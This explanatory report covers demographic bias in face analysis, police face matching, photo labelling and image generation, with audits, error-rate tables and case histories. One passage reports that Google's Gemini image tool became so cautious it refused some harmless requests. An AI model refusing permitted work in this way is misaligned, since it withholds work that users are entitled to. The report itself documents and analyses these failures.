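*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) repeated the CelebSET test and found that gender accuracy had slipped only marginally, while age accuracy at Amazon and Microsoft had dropped by more than 15%. Changes to the companies' models may have made age estimates worse, though small differences in how the two teams prepared or scored the photographs could also account for some of the drop. *Two-Face* also tested the services on CelebSET pictures with added visual noise, such as the grain of a photo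 filter. On these pictures, Microsoft's accuracy differed by at least 30 points between white and Black people on every task tested. An audit that uses only clean portraits could therefore miss serious failures on the kind of picture that people post online.

Everyday photographs were a harder test for gender classification as well. In August 2019, a year after the re-audit, Face++ misclassified 19% of the Black women whose faces it detected in 7,476 pictures from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. IBM misclassified 24%. For white men, the error rates were about 3% for Face++ and 2% for IBM. Microsoft's error rate for Black women was only about 4%, but its service found no face in about a fifth of the pictures, and missed men more often than women. Both parliamentary audits had excluded undetected faces, so their error rates could not have included such failures.

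Face++ had cut its gap on the parliamentary portraits to 3.6 points, but the August 2019 results show that a large failure remained on everyday pictures. The repair was therefore much less complete than the re-audit suggested. Face++ may still have improved on everyday pictures, since its 2017 error rate on them is unknown and may have been even higher.

*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) found much larger gaps using a different set of faces, website photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. The study counted Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies as the Global South. The table compares error rates on these photographs with the gap between men and women on CelebSET, which the study also used.

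| Service | Men, Global South | Women, Global North | Women, Global South | Gap between men and women on CelebSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.1% | 3.7% | 11.7% | 0.13 points |
| Amazon | 1.2% | 4.6% | 17.9% | 0.75 points |
| Face++ | 0.2% | 10.3% | 38.8% | 0.87 points |

Face++ misclassified women cricketers from the Global South more often than it had misclassified darker-skinned women in 2017, even though all three companies appeared to have solved the problem on the celebrity test. The two Face++ error rates come from different people and different kinds of photograph, so they don't show that Face++ got worse. The type of photograph clearly matters. On 142 standardised portraits of people from New Delhi, Microsoft made no errors and Amazon made very few. Face++ still had a 19-point gap between men and women on those portraits, so poor photographs alone don't explain its errors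 on Indian women.

Such gaps last even though a remedy is known. In the same paper, researchers took DeepFace, a free program that correctly classified only 30% of women from the Global South in a held-out test, and trained it further on 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country. Its accuracy for those women rose to 89%. Accuracy for men from the same countries fell from 100% to 91%, so part of the gain came from the program answering "female" more often, after previously labelling too many people male. With 32 photographs, accuracy was 80% for the women and 97% for the men, and the retrained program also did better on five other sets of faces. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial service in this way, because the company controls the model.

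The benchmark's categories leave some people out. Software from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others was 95% accurate for cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but often misidentified trans people, according to University of Colorado Boulder research that VentureBeat reported. An audit that sorts everyone into four groups by skin type and apparent gender cannot detect that failure, so a company could close its measured gap without misidentifying fewer trans people.

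### Companies leave the market

IBM removed face analysis from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. Raji and colleagues wrote that these moves keep some developers from using flawed software but also make it harder for outsiders to test, even though business customers may still be using it.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon said it would pause police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its products until the United States had a federal law on the technology. These two limits restricted who could use the software but did not change its accuracy. They also mainly concerned matching a face to a person's identity, which is a separate task from gender classification. The US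 National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that error rates in that matching task differed by group.

Microsoft went further and announced that it would retire its gender classification feature in 2023, along with others that, in words quoted in Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, purport "to infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, and makeup". By then Microsoft had repaired the feature more thoroughly than IBM or Face++ had repaired theirs, so poor scores on the original benchmark cannot have been the reason. Withdrawal may well have been better than repair. Raji and colleagues had argued that gender classification can do harm even when the software returns the expected label, because it reinforces stereotypes and leaves out people who are neither male nor female.

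Outsiders would now have trouble repeating the 2017 test on the services that remain. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. It decided instead to release the three services' answers from the original audit, which researchers can reanalyse but cannot use to test a newer product.

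## Face matching: better algorithms and the UK police database

Face matching software judges whether two photographs show the same person. A false match can lead police to arrest the wrong person, which is more serious than the insult a gender classifier's mistake may cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured how often matching algorithms mistake one person for another within different demographic groups. Error rates differ far less between groups for some algorithms than for others. But better algorithms help only if they are installed, and British police kept using a biased search tool long after the government had learned of the bias.

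### How one threshold produces unequal errors

In one-to-one matching, the software compares one photograph with another, as when someone unlocks a phone or passes through a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it compares a photograph, called the probe, with every face in a database. Police do this to try to identify someone caught on camera.

The software computes a similarity score for each pair of photographs and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a system applies one fixed threshold to everyone because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph being checked. Photographs of two different people from one group may score higher, on average, than those of two different people from another group, so the first group gets more false matches.

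Suppose that comparing the faces of two different people gives an average similarity score of 30 if both are from group C and 40 if both are from group D. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. For simplicity, each search covers only faces from the person's own group.

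| Threshold | Faces in database | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.03% | 3.1% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 2.8% | 96% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 2.8% |

The averages are only one standard deviation apart, but at a threshold of 80 and with 1,000 faces, group D's false-match rate is about 110 times group C's. Only the far end of each curve reaches the threshold, so a small shift in the curve greatly changes how much of it reaches that far. Raising the threshold to 90 almost eliminates group D's false matches, although the ratio between the groups grows to about 290. If the database then grows a hundredfold, group D's rate returns nearly to its original level.

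The example shows why an algorithm can work well for most people and very badly for a few, and why a threshold strict enough for a small database may be too lax for a large one. It is simplified, since real scores may not follow a bell curve and some search programs do more than run one-to-one comparisons.

The two kinds of error can also fall on different groups. In NIST's illustration, the group with more false matches has fewer missed matches, as would happen if its scores were higher for both true and false pairs. A single threshold then produces more false suspects in that group and more missed culprits in the other.

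Better cameras would do little to reduce the false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes them mainly to real similarity between faces, which leads algorithms to produce false matches even from pristine photographs. Similarity scores can also be high across a whole group because developers trained their algorithms on too few of its members. Missed matches depend much more on photographic problems, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height.

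### What NIST has measured since 2019

In December 2019, NIST reported tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. The tests used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government databases. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Among algorithms developed in the United States, American Indians had the highest false positive rate.

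Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. The study did not investigate causes, but its main author, Patrick Grother, thought the training data might explain this. He called the results "an encouraging sign" that more varied data could help.

To test one-to-many matching, NIST searched an FBI database of 1.6 million police photographs. African American women had higher rates of false positives, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms whose false positive rates differed least between groups were also among the most accurate, so developers did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups more equally. These results were public more than a year before the Home Office, the British government department in charge of policing, updated the police search tool in 2021.

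NIST has continued to test new algorithms, and its tables now rank them by how evenly they treat demographic groups. The algorithms still vary widely. Among the examples NIST picked out from one set of one-to-many searches, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another's was no more than three times as high. For West African women, one example's rate was about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women.

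These ratios partly reflect who was in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group, correcting for group size lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. Most of the difference in false matches therefore seems to come from the software, and the uncorrected ratios made the problem look much smaller for West African women than for East Asian women.

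A system that ranks high overall can still have a large gap in error rates between groups. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The system that performed best as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This does not show that the gap has grown since 2019, because the earlier range of 10 to 100 was for whole racial groups, while the 358 is for two narrow groups defined by age, sex and region. The extremes tend to be further apart when people are divided into more groups.

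Because of how NIST sets thresholds, an algorithm can improve greatly in its tests without helping the worst-served group much. In its one-to-one tables of false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall rate, three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. An algorithm that gets better at telling faces apart will then miss fewer true matches, but its overall false match rate will stay the same. The worst-served group gets fewer false matches only if the algorithm spreads them more evenly across groups. Customers usually set thresholds in a similar way, by aiming for a particular false positive rate, so they can easily use a general improvement to find more people rather than to make fewer false accusations.

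That weakens the hope that better models will fix rare failures without anyone trying to. It also makes the choice of algorithm more important. NIST tests prototypes, not finished products, but a buyer could still check its tables to see which developers had kept the gap small.

### The search tool of the Police National Database

The Police National Database combines records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales and from other British police bodies. Its face search compares a probe, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. The Home Office buys the software, and police forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

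The Home Office says the face search began in 2013. But according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), the biometrics commissioner, an independent watchdog, learned at a meeting of police chiefs in April 2014 that it had gone live five days earlier. He had asked the police three months before to keep him informed.

In 2021 the Home Office updated the search algorithm. Its tests the following year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But women still had more false positives than men, and performance varied between racial groups. Earlier versions had similar problems and were less accurate overall.

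The improvement also made the tool more popular. Wilding reports that police ran nearly 20,000 searches in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, and Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* puts the 2024 number at more than 250,000. Because police were searching so much more often, a group probably got more false matches in 2024 than before the update, unless the update cut its false match rate by more than nine-tenths.

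In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the tool. A minister later said, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the test was meant to help forces check whether they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. The minister's explanation did not mention the officers who used the software or the people it misidentified.

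The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police used, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database. It then says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups.

At a lower threshold, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the technology news site DIGIT. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article about a London police trial of face matching on officers' phones, gives a rate of 9.9% for Black women. For every 1,000 searches in each group for people who are not in the database, these rates mean fewer than one false match for white people, 40 for Asian people, 55 for Black people and 99 for Black women. If about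 half of the Black people in the test were women, the rate for Black men was only about 1%, a difference that results by race alone would have hidden.

The findings reached those responsible slowly:

| Who learned of the bias | When |
|---|---|
| Home Office officials | March 2024 |
| Police chiefs | September 2024 |
| Home Office ministers | October 2024 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | late November 2025 |
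| The public | December 2025 |

The dates for officials and ministers come from a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), and the date for police chiefs from Wilding and Boffey. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

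Some delay was reasonable, because the March 2024 findings were a draft and the Home Office discussed them with NPL before receiving the final report in April 2025. But police chiefs thought the draft solid enough to act on in September 2024, and the public didn't learn of the findings for another 15 months.

### A month at the higher threshold

When police chiefs heard about the bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, immediately ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, this significantly reduced the bias across race, age and sex. The NPCC reversed the order a month later.

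Forces had complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

The police had a serious point. If NPL's test rates also hold in real searches, only about 10% of searches would have returned a match even if every one had been for a Black woman who was not in the database. The actual figure was 56%, so on that assumption most of the searches that returned a match must have included the right person, and the higher threshold must have lost most of those. Some of the crimes would have gone unsolved, including some with Black or Asian victims.

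However, the test rates may not hold for police searches, which often use blurred or badly angled pictures that can score poorly even against the right person. The 56% and 14% figures count searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong. To find out how many correct matches the higher threshold lost, the police could have run a sample of old searches at both settings and checked which candidates later proved correct. They could also have tried settings in between, which might have kept more leads while still removing much of the bias.

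Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London's police face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the tool was useful only if its users accepted the bias. He added that false matches waste police time as well as harming the people involved. A force that counts leads can easily overlook this wasted time, because a false lead counts as much as a true one until someone investigates it.

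Raising the threshold was the fastest protection available, with no need to wait for a supplier, but it did not fix the software, which was no better at telling faces apart. It was also just as quick to undo. Officers who lost leads noticed immediately and could complain to a national body, while people who might be wrongly matched did not know that anyone had changed a setting.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using in late 2025. Later figures suggest it was still low. In the year to 31 March 2026, police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of a report by the police inspectorate. The inspectorate may have counted somewhat differently from the NPCC, but 74% is far above the 14% that the higher threshold produced.

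### Whether human checks make up for the bias

According to the Home Office summary, a trained operator looks at the pictures the software returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and looks for other evidence. The police treat the match as intelligence, which can direct an investigation but is not proof. After NPL's findings, the police reissued their guidance and reminded operators of these rules.

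NIST's guidance gives this argument some support. It describes searches without a threshold, in which the software simply lists the most similar faces, as suitable for investigations where people judge the candidates, such as police work after a crime. Every such search returns somebody, so the false positive identification rate no longer differs between groups. Avoiding misidentification then depends on whether people can reject the wrong candidates.

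Reviewing the candidate matches is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces from millions. If it scores a group's faces as too alike, the reviewer will see more wrong candidates with high scores. An officer might also read a high score as a high probability of guilt, although NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities.

Both checks can fail, as they did for Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer. Wilding reports that police arrested him at home in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, where he had never been. He had been working at the time of the crime. He spent 10 hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect. When he asked whether it looked like him, they laughed at how little it did.

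Choudhury found out about the face search only after he complained. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, told him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest. But that comparison was meant to catch such errors. The arrest came 22 months after the Home Office had received NPL's first findings. Nobody has shown that the higher threshold would have prevented the arrest, since that depends on the score his photograph received.

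In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested for stalking offences. He had been 32nd in a list of possible matches. If each entry was a different person, at least 31 of the first 32 were innocent, so his place on the list was very weak evidence. The officers seem more at fault than the software. Wilding, who reported the case, does not say which database the force searched. Lawyers told Wilding that other claims were under way.

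Live cameras that scan passers-by for wanted people also make mistakes. In London, officers held Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime activist, for more than 20 minutes after cameras misidentified him. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo went to the High Court to challenge the police's use of the technology.

According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. This is weak reassurance, because Choudhury would not have known to report a wrongful arrest if he had not complained, and a person who is questioned and released may never learn why the police came. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asked the Home Secretary how her department tracked such arrests and how many there had been.

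The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, it found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Someone could therefore become a suspect with no record of why. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

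Earlier audits support this. The ICO found that five forces' searches of stored photographs complied with data protection rules less well than their live cameras did, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*. Live cameras attract far more public attention, which may be why police have managed them more carefully.

Human checks probably stop most false matches, or there would be many more known cases. But about 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026, so if the checks let through a wrong person in even one in 1,000 of those, police would investigate more than 200 innocent people a year. Given the error rates NPL measured, a disproportionate number of them would be Black or Asian.

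### The replacement and the old photographs

NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's search software, FaceVACS-DBScan ID, when Cognitec was already selling version 5.9. Police were missing any improvements in the newer version, although the 2021 update had shown that a later version is not necessarily fairer. Microsoft and Face++ updated their online gender classifiers within about six months of the auditors' notice, but to change the national police tool, the Home Office must buy a new system, test it and connect it to a database that every force depends on.

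The Home Office chose to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. NPL also tested the Idemia algorithm and found no statistically significant difference between groups at certain settings. The Home Office planned to try it in police work in early 2026.

The new software is almost certainly a large improvement, though "no significant difference" does not mean that its error rates are equal across groups. If NPL had run 400 searches for Black women who were not in the database, the old software, at the lower threshold, would have returned a false match in about 40 of them. If the new software returned none, chance could not explain the difference, but its true rate for Black women could still be as high as 0.75%, about 19 times the old software's rate for white people. Fussey raised a similar objection in 2023, when London's police cited an NPL test as evidence that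 their live cameras, which use a different algorithm, were free of bias. He said there was too little data to support that claim.

In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted the minister had said only that the new algorithm "can be used" at settings without significant bias, and asked whether police had to use those settings. If they don't have to, forces that want more leads could again ask for a lower threshold, and the new software might then show a gap between demographic groups that NPL's favourable results do not cover.

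The committee also inferred from the minister's letter that police outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm. By then, two years had passed since NPL's first findings and about four since the Home Office's own tests in 2022, which had already found differences by sex and race. Engineers had solved the problem well enough for the government to buy a new algorithm, but most forces apparently did not have it.

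Police could also have reduced false matches without new software, by deleting photographs they should not have kept. Choudhury was in the database because police had arrested him by mistake in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept his picture. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge. In 2021, the biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping most custody photographs indefinitely, and two years later he told Wilding that the problem continued. The inspectorate found in 2026 that forces still held pictures they should have deleted.

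Deleting the photographs would protect the people most clearly entitled to protection, because a search cannot return a deleted photograph, though it would not make the software fairer. The police have had 14 years to delete them. Better face recognition has made keeping them more harmful, since an old photograph that once sat unused in a local file can now make its subject a suspect anywhere in the country.

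In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor police and enforce standards. If those powers cover thresholds and the deletion of photographs, police forces could no longer get a protection reversed within a month by complaining to their own national council.

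## Google Photos and the blocked gorilla label

In 2015, Google stopped its photo app from finding gorillas. Few people lost anything they cared about, and the block was still in place eight years later. British police chiefs, by contrast, dropped the higher threshold within a month because it deprived officers of leads they wanted.

Google Photos, released in May 2015, sorted people's pictures by what they showed and gave each group a heading. On Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, tweeted a screenshot in which the app had filed selfies of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas", an old racist insult. The same screenshot had sensible headings for aeroplanes, skyscrapers and bikes, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

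Alciné tweeted because he expected a faster response that way, according to Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2025), a repost of a July 2015 news report. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours later, he wrote that a fix was under way. As an immediate remedy, Google removed the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas, which the report described as temporary. According to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger also promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

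The usual argument for releasing a product and patching it later, which the 2015 report used to explain the episode, is weak here. Two former Google employees later said that the training pictures had included too few Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Google's experience with another product suggests that wider testing could have caught the problem. Some years later, its Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and Google rushed to fix the problem before customers had the product, a person familiar with the incident told the newspaper.

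### Testing the block in 2018 and 2023

In January 2018, the magazine Wired tested Google Photos on more than 40,000 images, including many of animals. Searches for baboons, orangutans and many other species worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing.

Other Google products could name a gorilla at the time, including the Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service that Google sold to other companies. Google Lens, which identifies things from a photograph, could not. Google therefore had software that recognised gorillas, and had chosen where to let people use it. Wired's results rule out an inability to recognise gorillas as the obstacle, but they leave open whether Google could stop the software from ever mistaking a person for one. A program might correctly label 99 of every 100 gorillas and still give the same label to one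 Black person in a million.

The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, and also tried three competing apps.

| App | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape | Found most, but almost no primates |
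| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Found them, along with similar animals |

A set of 44 images is far too small to measure an error rate, but it is enough to detect a block. An app that finds kangaroos and cats but no apes is almost certainly blocking results for apes. OneDrive found no animals at all, so its failure to find gorillas doesn't indicate a block. Google confirmed its block, saying that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

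Google's block had grown since 2018 and now covered baboons and orangutans too. Lens also did not name any of the four apes and monkeys that the reporters showed it, although it could evidently match the gorilla, since it returned pictures of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

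There is some evidence that the underlying confusion continued after Google blocked the label. In Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the research group AlgorithmWatch gave Cloud Vision lighter- and darker-skinned versions of cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough to make the service label it as an animal instead of a human. Apple's software also labeled darker-skinned characters "Animal", though it had once given a white colleague's children the same label. Drawings are an unusual input and the group tested only a few, so the results don't give an error rate for photographs. They do suggest that Google had blocked particular words while similar errors continued under labels such as "Mammal".

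### Whether Gemini-based search still has the block

Selier's *Ask Photos* (2024) announced a search feature for Google Photos based on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Users ask a question in ordinary language, and Gemini looks at the pictures to answer it. Google later added the older keyword search to the feature to speed up simple requests such as "dogs".

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Ask Photos can find a gorilla. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reported complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A blocked label would explain that, but so would poor search, since users had similar trouble finding pictures by the text in them.

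Google Photos seems to block some other search terms too. In August 2026, a user found that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either Ask Photos or the classic search, though a search for "hemp" did find the user's pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). If Google still blocks "gorilla" in the same way, a search for "silverback" might get around the block. Anyone with zoo photographs could test this, but a successful search wouldn't show how often the software still mistakes people for apes.

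### Why a company keeps a block

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, while a wrong label perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She added that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface.

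Google has little to gain from lifting the block and much to lose, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose lifting the block would let people make 100,000 successful gorilla searches a day, each worth one cent to Google, for a total gain of $1,000 a day. Nearly half a billion people search Google Photos each month, according to Aspinall's *Improved search in Google Photos* (2024), so 100,000 is possible but probably generous. If another racist label in the news would cost Google $10 million, lifting the block would be profitable only if that happened less than once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

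Selier wrote that users upload more than 6 billion photos a day. If a tenth of them show dark-skinned people, users upload 6 trillion such photos in 10,000 days. Even if only one wrong label in 1,000 reached the news, the software could mislabel no more than one in 6 billion of these photos to keep news reports to one in that period.

Engineers can't demonstrate anything close to that. If they check a million photographs of dark-skinned people and find no error, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. At 600 million such photos a day, that would still allow up to 1,800 racist labels daily. To show a rate below one in 6 billion, they would have to check about 18 billion photographs without finding an error. Google could have repaired the software well by any ordinary standard and still be unable to prove it safe enough to unblock the label.

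The calculation includes only Google's potential losses, but the people insulted would probably make the same choice, since a zoo picture missing from search results is a small loss. It is harder to justify a block this broad. Google could withhold the label only when the software also detects a person in the picture, which is one way to read Zunger's promise about "words to be careful about". Most zoo photographs would then be searchable again. But the two checks may fail together, because a program that mistakes a dark-skinned face for an ape may well not detect a person there either. Several commercial services had failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face.

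Another option is a stricter threshold, which Google has used for a different offensive label. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch showed that Cloud Vision labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. Kayser-Bril wrote that Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence is very high. This makes the error rarer but still possible. Google apparently accepts the remaining risk for guns, which its business customers may have good reason to detect, but not for apes.

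Amazon's app returned photos of primates in 2023, so a large company can make a different choice from Google's. Amazon may have had better software, fewer dark-skinned users or no similar scandal in its past, but a test of 44 images cannot establish which of these explains the difference.

### What the block costs

The block quickly stopped Google Photos from labeling Black people as gorillas. The obvious drawback is for people who photograph primates, and it is small for most of them. The New York Times cited only one complaint, a 2019 post on Apple's support forum saying that the software "can't find monkeys."

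The greater harm is to dark-skinned users. The software applied the gorilla label because it was trained on too few faces like theirs, and the same weakness could affect other functions that haven't been blocked. Google says it has improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image collections. But users can't check whether the original error is fixed, because the label is blocked. Alciné told the newspaper that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

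Blocking the label also cut off the feedback needed to fix errors after release. When Google Photos launched, users could remove a wrong label, and those corrections were supposed to make the software more accurate over time, but users can't correct a label that never appears. If the software still confuses a user's daughter with an ape, neither the family nor the reporters who might have put pressure on Google will know. Google's staff are unlikely to come across the error by chance because the pictures are private. Zunger had to ask Alciné before looking at his account, and people at Google do not review Ask Photos answers unless the user sends feedback or, in rare cases, to deal with abuse.

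Google can still test the software privately by running it on pictures with the label switched on and showing the results only to engineers. Outsiders with access to a model can also test it without exposing the public to racist labels. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave several models videos from two collections, one of which featured 3,011 volunteers. It had the models choose among 1,000 standard labels, including "gorilla", and compared how often they gave harmful labels to people of different ages, genders and skin tones. Finding no failures among 3,011 people would show only that the failure affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. But if Google published even a figure that precise, the public would learn more about the promised repair than the company has disclosed since 2015.

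Better general models may not remove the need for such tests. The former employees blamed the 2015 error on missing pictures of Black people, which a larger collection could supply. But large collections taken from the web also contain the insult. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) examined LAION, a family of huge public datasets of captioned pictures, and found entries with "gorilla" in the caption that an automatic detector had flagged as hateful. A model trained on such data could learn the racist association unless its developer filters the data or corrects the model afterwards.

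Google may have repaired the software long ago, but after more than 11 years it has published no test that shows a repair.

### Facebook's "primates" prompt and Gemini's pictures of people

Facebook made a similar mistake in September 2021, when it asked people who had watched a newspaper's video about Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video had been online since June 2020, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Nobody has established how many viewers saw the prompt in those 14 months. Facebook responded after Darci Groves, a former employee, tweeted a friend's screenshot of the prompt and asked her friends at the company to escalate it. The company apologised the next day.

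Google had removed a few words, but Facebook switched off its whole topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause. Turning off the feature prevents related insults that a list of blocked words would miss. It also removes more functionality, although viewers probably didn't much miss the prompts asking if they wanted to see similar content.

Google had a stronger reason to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, which it switched off in February 2024, than to restore the gorilla label. The feature had been available for about three weeks when users complained of historically inaccurate images. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused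 some harmless requests. Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). It took about six months. Axios's *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported that Google announced the feature's return on 28 August. It would use a new model, Imagen 3, and be available first to paying users, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* cited technical improvements, better test sets and exercises in which testers tried to provoke failures, but gave no error rates. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

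Two differences probably explain why Google lifted this block and kept the other. Pictures of people are a large part of what customers want from an image generator, so Google had a commercial reason to end the pause quickly. The failure was also easy to reproduce. A tester could enter a few hundred requests for historical images and see whether the new model did better, rather than search billions of photographs for one error.

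Google restored the feature without necessarily solving the problem its original tuning was meant to address. Raghavan had written that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. Balestrio (2026) used four prompts that specified no skin colour or gender to generate 3,200 images with Google's later Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of each model's pictures showed people whom the study classed as white. The study did not repeat the historical requests behind the 2024 complaints, so Google may well have fixed those. Without comparable figures for the earlier models, nobody can say whether the lack of variety had returned or had been there all along.

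## Speech recognition for minority accents and atypical speech

Outside researchers have been measuring speech recognisers' errors on minority accents for years. These errors have remained measurable because a company can't stop supporting an accent without turning away the people who have it, whereas Google could hide its photo app's mistake by removing a label.

Most of them use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recogniser that turned "the salt shaker is empty" into "the sword sheikah is empty". Two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate is 40%.

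### Five commercial systems in 2020

The usual baseline is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Black speakers varied in how much they used African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. The researchers selected 2,141 clips from each group, nearly 20 hours in all, so that the two sets were similar in speaker age, gender and clip length.

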